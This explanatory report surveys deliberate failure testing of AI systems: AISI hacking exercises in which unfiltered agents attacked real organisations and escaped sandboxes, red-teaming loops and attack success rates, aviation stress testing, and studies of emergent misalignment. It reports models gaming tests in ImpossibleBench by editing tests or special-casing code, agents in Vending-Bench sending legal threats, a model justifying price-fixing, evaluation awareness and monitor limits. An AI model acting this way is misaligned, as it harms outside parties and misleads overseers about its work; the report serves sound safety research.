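# Deliberately probing how AI systems fail: safety value, risks and safeguards

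## What does it mean to probe how an AI system fails?

Probing an AI system means deliberately putting it under conditions in which it may misbehave and recording what it does. Most of the systems probed are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers, government scientists and outside researchers all run these tests. In 2025 several companies added protections to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

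In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven of them a hacking exercise. Each model had to work through a simulated network, called a cyber range, and solve a challenge there, such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers ran the exercise 122 times across two ranges. They had switched off the filters developers normally use to block hacking and given the models access to the open internet.

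There is a reason for these conditions, though they sound reckless. If a model fails to break into a network while its filters are on, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter stopped it. This matters because a criminal may find a way round the filter. AISI wanted to know the most the models could do, and it allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it too. Most of the attempts went as planned, but in ten the models acted against real people and organisations. This was one of several such incidents that came to light that summer.

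### The parts of a test

A model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that acts over many steps without a person directing each one. It acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. During a test, an agent can therefore take actions such as sending an email, as well as produce alarming text.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Testers repeat runs because the same model often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. A transcript records what the model wrote during a run, which tools it used and what the tools returned. In September 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, searched its past tests for incidents, a first automatic scan left 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, which the company did using Claude. A transcript may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning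 it writes out before it acts or answers. Testers read this reasoning for clues to why an agent took a step, though it is weaker evidence than the step itself.

The agent acts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a test from affecting anything outside it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which describes software that the institute gives other testers for free, distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the tools an agent may use, barriers between the agent and the machine that hosts it, and control over its network connections. A sandbox can therefore provide one kind of isolation without another. In the July exercise, it isolated the agents from AISI's own systems but let them access the internet.

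A safeguard is a protection added around a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or actions. Many models have also learned in training to refuse such requests. This refusal is part of the model itself and harder to switch off, so developers sometimes prepare a version that refuses less. Switching off safeguards and using such a version are both part of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Elicitation also includes giving the model a bigger computing budget. In AISI's hacking tests, a model's results kept improving up to the spending limit, so a tester who stops early will underrate the model.

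Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Scoring is easy because the agent either has the flag or does not. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine the skills that these tasks test one at a time. "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. AISI found that, within weeks, a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and also finished a second range that no model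 had solved before.

### Three ways into a failure regime

A failure regime is a set of conditions under which an AI system stops behaving as its developers intend. A model can behave well in thousands of ordinary conversations but fail repeatedly when the user becomes hostile or the task is impossible, and those failures would barely affect an average over ordinary use. To probe the model, testers have to create those conditions, which they can do in three ways: giving it adversarial input, testing it in out-of-distribution conditions, or removing safeguards.

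Adversarial input is material that someone has written or altered to make the system fail, such as a disguised request for forbidden information or an instruction planted in a web page for an agent to find. Testers use it to act as an attacker would. This is an old weakness in machine learning. For over a decade, researchers have studied doctored images that fool image-recognition systems, but they have made little progress towards systems that resist them, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025).

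Out-of-distribution conditions are data or situations unlike those on which developers trained the system, and they can arise without an attacker. A model trained on X-rays from one hospital may misread those from another hospital with a different machine. For agents, the unfamiliar element is often the task itself, such as a goal that cannot be reached or a tool that keeps returning the same error. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as having no legitimate solution. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but says this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether an impossible task is strictly out-of-distribution, because developers publish little about what they train on.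 Testers often use the looser term stress-testing, which covers unusual load, difficulty, conflict or error, with or without an adversary.

Removing safeguards is the least natural of these routes, because ordinary customers never use a model in that state, but it is routine. Anthropic describes it as standard for hacking tests, and OpenAI (2026) runs such tests without the filters used on its public products to estimate the most its models can do. People outside the laboratory could also use a model without safeguards if they stole a copy or got past the filters. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, any user can remove its safeguards.

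With the filters off, testers may also want to measure what a model is inclined to do unasked, not just what it is able to do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI told the model only to complete a hacking exercise and tested whether it would attempt unsanctioned attacks. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that the testers disabled the filters because filters are meant to block such attempts and would have prevented them from measuring what the model would try. A model might score high on ability and low on inclination, or the reverse, and a developer would respond differently to each result.

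In practice the conditions overlap. The July exercise involved no adversary, since nobody was trying to trick the agents into attacking strangers, but it lacked safeguards and, in some runs, set an apparently impossible task. That combination makes it hard to tell afterwards which condition caused the damage.

### Accuracy tests and monitoring

An ordinary accuracy test measures a system's average performance on a fixed set of questions meant to represent normal use. A probe looks for conditions in which that average is misleading, and a single well-documented failure can be worth reporting even if it took hundreds of runs to find. The distinction is blurry, since the 73% for expert capture-the-flag tasks is also an average. That exercise counts as a probe because the testers picked a dangerous skill and directed the model to use it.

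Developers also monitor their systems in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning to stop it before it causes harm. Monitoring is realistic because the users and the stakes are real. But it can catch a failure only after something has started to go wrong for a real user, and a rare combination of circumstances may not occur until millions of people depend on the system.

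A probe lets testers choose when and where the rare combination occurs. The probe still needs monitoring, as AISI found in July. It had built nothing to monitor the exercise as it ran, and the alarm came from general security software that detected data leaving the building's systems by an unusual route. Testers can also probe monitors. To find out what monitors miss, an AISI team attacks the ones AI companies use internally.

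### From war games to AI companies

Red-teaming is the best-known form of probing. People or models play the adversary and search for harmful behaviour. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up permanent red teams to challenge their colleagues' assumptions.

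Computer security borrowed the idea of red-teaming long before AI did. The US National Security Agency sent red teams against classified systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to test their own systems in much the same way. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of red-teaming unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held until then.

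Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost part of the military practice it came from. A military red team questioned the plan, including whether to go ahead with it, whereas AI red teams mostly look for flaws in an existing model. Sinha and colleagues make a more practical criticism, citing a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage. In computer security, this is when a team and its client agree on the rules of engagement, including which systems are off limits. The omission looks worse after the summer of 2026 than it did when they wrote.

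The older methods apply only partly to AI models, however. A programmer can often fix a conventional security flaw with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and a tester who triggers a failure often cannot tell why it occurred.

Developers do much of the testing, sometimes on models that no outsider has seen. An internal research model was chiefly responsible for OpenAI's incident in July 2026. Companies also hire contractors such as Irregular, which ran a capture-the-flag evaluation of OpenAI's models that same month, according to CyberScoop. Britain's AISI and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments, and in 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) also tests agents, and it joined another nonprofit,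 Redwood Research, to investigate how OpenAI's models had behaved in the July incident. The other testers are independent researchers and hobbyists, like those who gathered at DEF CON.

Access strongly affects what each of these groups can learn. AISI can test models with the developer's filters switched off because developers treat it as a trusted partner. Independent researchers usually work with the public product, filters included, or with a model anyone can download.

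### Why informative tests are dangerous

Removing a model's protections lets testers measure the model without its filter, and making the test realistic makes the result more likely to hold outside the test. The ranges on which Mythos Preview did so well had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the model states it, is called evaluation awareness, and it gives testers another reason to make their tests realistic.

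The same two choices create the danger. An agent without filters has one fewer barrier to completing an attack, and a realistic environment is liable to contain real things to attack. The software developer Willison (2026) called it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents went after outside targets, given open internet access and disabled filters. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Restricting internet access is safer but does not guarantee containment. OpenAI's tests in July gave the models no direct internet access, but they still reached the internet and other companies' systems. Containment also becomes harder as models improve, because a model worth testing for dangerous skills may have them.

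AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after July. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of each run, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the meantime, AISI kept the filters off when it tested GPT-6 Astra but used language models to simulate everything the agent touched, so none of its actions reached a real system. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The simulations alone cannot show whether it would have done the same to real targets.

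## How do testers search for failures?

A tester who has switched off a model's filters, or set it an impossible task, still has to find the inputs that make it fail, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars faced this problem before AI companies did and have defined it precisely. Most testing of language models is a less formal version of the same search.

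### The set of failing trajectories

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a safety test as a contest in a simulator. The system under test acts in an environment, and an adversary disturbs that environment to make the system break a safety property. For a self-driving car, a disturbance might be sensor noise or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. One disturbance is rarely enough to cause an accident, so the adversary picks a whole sequence of them, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), which engineers call a disturbance trajectory. The simulator turns x into a sequence of states, f(x). If ψ stands for the state sequences that respect the safety property, the failing trajectories form the set

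F = {x : f(x) ∉ ψ}

Testers can ask three things about this set:

- **Falsification:** find any x in F.
- **Most-likely failure analysis:** find the x in F with the highest p(x), where p(x) is a model of how probable each trajectory is in the real environment.
- **Failure probability estimation:** compute the probability that a trajectory drawn from p falls in F.

A single example of a system failing can be enough to show an engineer a bug. But the example may be useless if no software could have prevented the failure, as when an oncoming car swerves at the last moment and causes a crash. Most-likely failure analysis screens out such freak cases by searching for the most probable failures. Regulators deciding whether to certify a system need to know how likely it is to fail.

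Ideally, an engineer would prove that F is empty. Mathematicians can do this for small neural networks by analysing their internal weights, but the proofs do not scale to networks with billions of weights. Testers can instead treat the system as a black box, feeding it inputs and observing its outputs. A black-box search can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists what a search that finds no failures does prove as one of the field's open questions.

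Drawing trajectories at random works badly when failures are rare. A better search uses a cost function, a measure of how close each trial came to failing, and tries more trajectories like the near misses. This finds failures quickly but distorts any count of them. To recover a true probability, testers use importance sampling. They draw trajectories from an artificial distribution q that makes failures common, then correct for the distortion, as Lipkis and Agogino (2023) of NASA do in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*:

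estimated P(failure) = (1/n) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if trial i failed and 0 if it did not. If the test made a trajectory a thousand times more common than it is in reality, a failure on that trajectory counts as a thousandth of a failure. This correction requires knowing p, which will be difficult for tests of language models.

### Finding near-collisions between aircraft

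The best-documented case is ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched prototypes of ACAS X for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They had only the compiled software and couldn't see its internal state. They ran it in a simulator with simulated pilots, who obeyed its first instruction after five seconds, and a statistical model of how aircraft manoeuvre, built from US radar data. The adversary, a search algorithm, controlled the manoeuvres.

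The team wanted the most likely path to a near-collision:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , subject to the final state being a near-collision

Each factor is the probability of a disturbance given the state at that moment. The researchers turned this objective into a reward for a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error which choices score well:

- If the simulation ends in a near-collision, the program receives a fixed bonus.
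- If it ends without one, the program loses points in proportion to the aircraft's closest distance.
- At every earlier step, it receives log p(x | s), so an improbable manoeuvre costs it more than an ordinary one.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to a near-collision gets the highest total. If the bonus for a near-collision is large enough, the program first searches for any near-collision and then for a more likely one. Until it finds its first near-collision, the distance penalty guides the search, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 3,000.

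The team used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that keeps a branching record of the choices it has tried and spends most of its simulations on promising branches and some on neglected ones. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling found none.

The team started the encounters from positions likely to lead to trouble and then steered them towards it, so these figures are not accident rates. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated almost six million encounters without steering them towards trouble, a later prototype had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

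Many of the failures required unusual behaviour, such as a pilot first manoeuvring hard against the instruction. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier in such cases, but that would have caused more unnecessary alarms. A more useful finding was a failure involving three aircraft. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages, ended up with the same instruction and closed in on each other at matching climb rates. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

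The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and, with the roles reversed, 39 that occurred only with TCAS. The results formed part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later applied the method to self-driving cars, where a neural network found likelier failures than tree search did, with less computing. But such searches tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest of F unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). That is one reason Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues teach falsification and probability estimation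 together in their textbook *Algorithms for Validation*.

### What changes with language models

For a language model, the disturbances are any text it receives, including user messages, web pages and tool output. The safety property might be "never give working instructions for a nerve agent". *ProbeLLM* (2026) applies Monte Carlo tree search, the method the ACAS X team used, to language models to find groups of related errors.

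Two parts of the aviation method are much harder to supply for language models. The distance between two aircraft can be measured, but somebody has to judge whether a reply is harmful or how close it came. Developers also have no equivalent of the radar data. They can study past conversations, but these are little help in predicting what a determined attacker will try next year, so p(x) is mostly guesswork. As a result, most red-teaming of language models is falsification, and the failure rates it yields reflect the design of the test more than how often the model fails in real use.

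### Red-teaming by hand

Expert red-teaming starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, what they want, and what skills and access they have. A beginners' guide from Indicator, by the founder of a Google red team, has testers first define the harms and then invent personas of people who might cause them. Testers next write a library of prompts and explore freely. When an attack works, they turn that result into a "failure archetype", a general description of what went wrong, and design a more systematic attack around it. The guide also tells them to take notes that would let them reconstruct what they did, and not to produce illegal material even to prove a point.

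A professional team also needs to agree on what counts as a failure. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers and governments, checks whether a model will help with hacking. Before testing, the team lists eight kinds of attacker capability to cover, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. It also writes rules for scoring the request and the reply separately.

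Graders rate the request first, without seeing the reply, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious in hindsight. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who receives working code only has to find a target, while one who receives an explanation also has to write the code.

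The two scores together set the severity. Scale rates a working vulnerability scanner as medium if the user asked to check their own code, but critical if the user named a victim. Graders disregard cover stories and score each conversation as a whole, because several harmless-looking answers can add up to a weapon. A model can also fail by refusing too much, so the team writes four versions of one topic and checks that the model's caution rises with the risk.

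### Attacker, target and judge

Manual testing finds things that nobody thought to automate, but it is slow. In the automated version, one model writes the attacks, a second is the target and a third judges the result. Microsoft researchers Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a loop of this kind that chooses each test in the light of earlier ones. One round goes as follows:

1. The program reads its record of past tests and failures in each category of risk.
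2. It picks a category and a general strategy, such as adding time pressure or conflicting instructions.
3. It may fetch a known case from a public collection as a starting point.
4. The attacker model writes a new test, along with a description of what safe behaviour would look like.
5. The target answers, or acts using tools.
6. The judge decides whether the target failed and rates the severity, the likely reach of the harm, how reproducible the failure is and its own confidence.
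7. The program combines these ratings into a risk score and saves everything for the next round.

In step 2, CART uses Thompson sampling to balance pursuing a known weakness against checking neglected areas. For each category, the program draws a random number from a Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1) distribution, then tests the category with the highest draw. After six failures in ten tests, a category's draws average 0.58. A category with one test and no failures averages 0.33, but its draws vary widely, so it still gets tested fairly often. After 50 tests without a failure, the average drops to about 0.02 and the program rarely returns to that category. The attacker model must also vary the setting, language or format each time, or the loop would end up producing paraphrases of one successful attack.

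When testers probe an agent, they replace its tools with fakes that record each call and return a fixed answer, so a bad decision does no damage. Government institutes also used fake tools in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), accepting some loss of realism.

Zhang and colleagues compared their loop with the common practice of replaying a fixed list of prompts. The loop found more failures, and more serious ones on average, for every target they could compare. This is good evidence that adapting prompts helps testers find failures, but not that the models are more dangerous than the fixed lists suggested. The loop concentrates its tests where it has already found failures, and without a p(x) nobody can correct for this with importance sampling. The researchers warn against reading their figures as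 failure rates in real use.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the target to comply. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, write it as

ASR = E[J(T(A(I)), I)], with I drawn from D

An attacker rewrites a harmful request from a dataset as a prompt for the model under test. A judge scores the model's reply 1 if it fulfils the request and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is the average score over the dataset, so it depends on the attacker, the dataset and the judge as well as the model.

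Changing only the attack can greatly change the measured success rate. Yuan and colleagues compared attacks on Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, using the same requests and the same kind of judge throughout. A simple attack that revised its own prompts succeeded on 4% of requests, and two stronger published methods succeeded on 36% and 60%. The researchers' own system, which has a model design new attack programs and keeps the best of each generation, succeeded on 96%.

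The chance of finding a failure also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, while a model that reliably refuses a certain request may never comply. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

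In the same study, the judge model's verdicts matched the majority view of human raters 88.5% of the time. It tended to err towards counting attacks as successful, and did so for a quarter of the replies that people considered failures. The researchers also scored their attacks from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives credit for how useful a reply is to the attacker. The system with the 96% success rate scored 0.58. The two scales measure different things, so the gap is not simply error. But the attack programs could consult a judge while they worked, and the researchers selected them for high success rates, which may have favoured replies that satisfy the judge over replies that would help a criminal. The ranking of methods was more consistent across the two measures than the size of their scores. A rival method with a 36% success rate also scored lower on StrongREJECT, at 0.12.

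For this reason, the government institutes in the joint exercise had people check the judge models' verdicts and reported a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which the human and the judge model disagreed about pass or fail. They also defined success separately for each type of task. For example, a refusal passes when the user asks for help with fraud but fails when the request is harmless.

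### Impossible tasks, long tasks and groups of agents

Stress tests often don't need an attacker. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) made 100 maths problems harder to handle in graded steps, for instance by adding typing errors or irrelevant text, for 4,473 tests in all. The four models broke down at different levels depending on the type of stress. All of them did badly on conflicting instructions and on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to decline to answer.

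*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses impossible tasks to measure reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It starts from two standard sets of programming tasks, in which a model writes code and automatic tests check it. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the written description of the task. If the description implies that a function should return 2, for example, a test might require 3. The models were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a contradiction. An honest model should therefore score zero, and every pass counts as cheating.

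To make sure the tasks were impossible, the researchers discarded any altered test from the harder set, SWE-bench, that a known correct solution could still pass. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76% of the remaining 349 tasks when one expected value was wrong and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On the simpler set, it cheated on 2.9% of tasks when one expected value was wrong. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that gave the expected answer only when a test was running.

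These rates depend heavily on the conditions. On one version of the simpler set, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. The loosest instructions told it to follow the description and pass all the tests, but it could not do both, so calling that 92% cheating is questionable. The results under strict instructions are more convincing. Letting models submit repeatedly, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Letting them stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate on those tasks from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

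Very long tasks give rare failures more chances to occur. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overstepping at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 63% chance of overstepping at least once in a thousand steps. Steps are usually not independent, because an early mistake stays in the transcript and the agent builds on it. One CART strategy tests for this by planting a false assumption early and checking whether it carries over into later rounds. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) tracks how behaviour drifts over many rounds of hostile conversation, but it tests older models such as GPT-4o, and even a long conversation is much simpler than a day of unsupervised work.

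A group of agents can fail even when each would have behaved well alone. The three aircraft with conflicting messages are an example, since the coordination worked for any pair. Methods for testing groups of language-model agents are less mature. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) proposes comparing the stress that testers expect to put on such a group with the stress they observe, instead of only scoring the group's answers.

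### Taking the safeguards off

Testers can run all of these searches with a model's safeguards on or off. They turn the safeguards off to measure the model's skill separately from the strength of the safeguards. Suppose an attacker gets a dangerous request past the safeguards with probability a, and the model then completes it with probability b. A test with safeguards on measures only the product, a × b, and a can rise suddenly when someone publishes a new way around the safeguards. Removing the safeguards sets a to 1, so the test measures b alone.

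Testers then use elicitation to draw as much as they can out of a model, which can bring out bad behaviour along with skill. In ImpossibleBench, letting models submit repeatedly increased cheating but also raised their honest success rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%. Some researchers go further and deliberately train a fault into a model to study it. They call such a model a model organism.

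### Scale's comparison of open and closed models

In September 2026, Scale ran one of the larger recent tests of models with their safeguards on. It gave six models 1,849 hacking-related prompts, all written by people, and published the results on 24 November. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did worst, producing violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model had a violation rate under 16%, and the two best were under 1%.

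These percentages come from a judge model that marked a reply as a violation if it was aimed at attack and specific enough to act on, a simpler rule than Scale's two-part scoring. Relying on a single judge makes the rates uncertain, but the gap between 44% and under 1% is too wide for ordinary judging errors to explain. Each prompt was also a single message. An attacker can rephrase and try again, so the closed models' rates would probably rise with repeated attempts.

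The test measured whether models would comply more than whether their help would work. A reply can be specific enough to act on and still contain broken code, so Oathout and colleagues recommend also testing the model as a coding agent and having experts examine what it builds. For the open-weight model, 44% probably understates how much help a determined user could get, because that user can remove the remaining refusals. Scale concludes from the gap that a closed model's refusals of basic security questions do little good, because attackers will use a more permissive model. That argument is persuasive for questions such as how a port scanner works, but weaker for advanced attacks, where the open model may comply but lack the skill to help.

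## What has deliberate testing taught that ordinary use had not?

Scale knew in advance which failure it was counting. Researchers have used other tests to discover failures they hadn't known about, learn why a failure happens, or check whether a repair worked. A test can expose a failure without revealing its cause, and a repaired model can pass the test that exposed the failure but still fail under slightly different conditions.

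### Breakdown over long tasks

Early in 2025, language models could answer doctorate-level questions but did little of the world's office work. One suspected reason was that they lost track of what they were doing on long jobs. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this with a long job in which every step is easy.

In one simulation, an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. A second agent handles physical work such as filling the machine, and GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which usually takes five to ten hours, and ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The researchers ran each model five times and scored it on its final net worth, including unsold stock.

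The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it sold nothing in its worst run, and every model failed in some runs.

The trouble usually began with a small mistake, such as trying to stock the machine on the morning of a supplier's stated delivery date when the goods arrived later that day. A person would have waited, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then addressed a report to the FBI calling the $2 fee a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent legal threats with ever shorter deadlines, down to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions instead of carrying them out. A short test would have missed most of this, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically sold goods for about 100 simulated days before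 it stopped.

Backlund and Petersson discovered the failure but could explain it only by ruling out causes. Each agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but a simple memory limit does not easily explain the failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Across nine models, the day memory filled up was only weakly correlated with the day sales stopped (0.17), though a correlation based on nine averages is weaker evidence than the 51-day gap.

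Later tests have made the job bigger. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, its Arena version pits several agents against each other with one machine each, and other tests put an agent in charge of a supermarket or several online shops. Some tests also trace gains and losses to particular actions, because a final balance shows little about why an agent failed.

The models in the original test are now old, and business tests of newer models have exposed a different problem. In one test, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical.

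### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw without mentioning it. This produced a "model organism", a model that researchers can use to study how a failure arises.

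Researchers who deliberately trained a model to write insecure code found that it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced bad behaviour of many kinds. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) put the rate of misaligned answers at about 20% on general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and 65% when the wording evoked a coding task.

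Betley's team trained two comparison models to narrow down the cause. One was trained on secure answers to the same requests and stayed well behaved. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. That model also seemed well behaved, so insecure code alone did not explain the effect. Betley's team suggested that intent made the difference, because an assistant that puts security flaws in a user's program looks malicious unless the user wanted them for a legitimate reason.

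Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect extended beyond code. They trained models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each set caused broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, where the model learns only from a score and has no bad examples to copy.

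To see what had changed inside the models, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. They worked in four steps:

1. They recorded how active each feature was on the test questions before and after fine-tuning.
2. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 candidates whose activity had risen.
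3. They artificially strengthened these features in the original GPT-4o to see which ones caused misbehaviour, then weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models.
4. They looked up the texts that activated those features most.

One feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens the villain character because a villain would give such advice, and the model then imitates that character on other subjects too.

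Later work supports this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models and found that strengthening a single feature could make well-behaved ones give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web documents for the origin of these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

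The feature could help detect problems that misalignment tests miss. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the team's questions still detected no misalignment. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. That model had become more deceptive but scored zero on the main misalignment test.

### Repairs that hid the fault

Emergent misalignment looked easy to reverse at first. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with insecure code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

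Dubiński and colleagues, who included some of the discoverers, more rigorously tested three such repairs that developers could realistically use. They asked the usual questions, then reworded them to resemble the bad training data.

Models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but did so far more often when told to format their answers like code. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. With the formatting instruction, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% for a model whose mix contained only 20% insecure code.

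A user could set off such a fault by accident. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 harmless conversations, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o behaved almost perfectly on ordinary questions, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code layout.

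*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a way to reduce emergent misalignment. During training, the developer adds an instruction to each bad example, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and then leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour, training does less to change the model's normal character. The method greatly reduced emergent misalignment in several settings. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for ordinary questions, but found that innocent instructions, such as one telling the model to be truthful, could bring the misbehaviour back. In one experiment, even instructions that meant the opposite of the training instruction brought it back.

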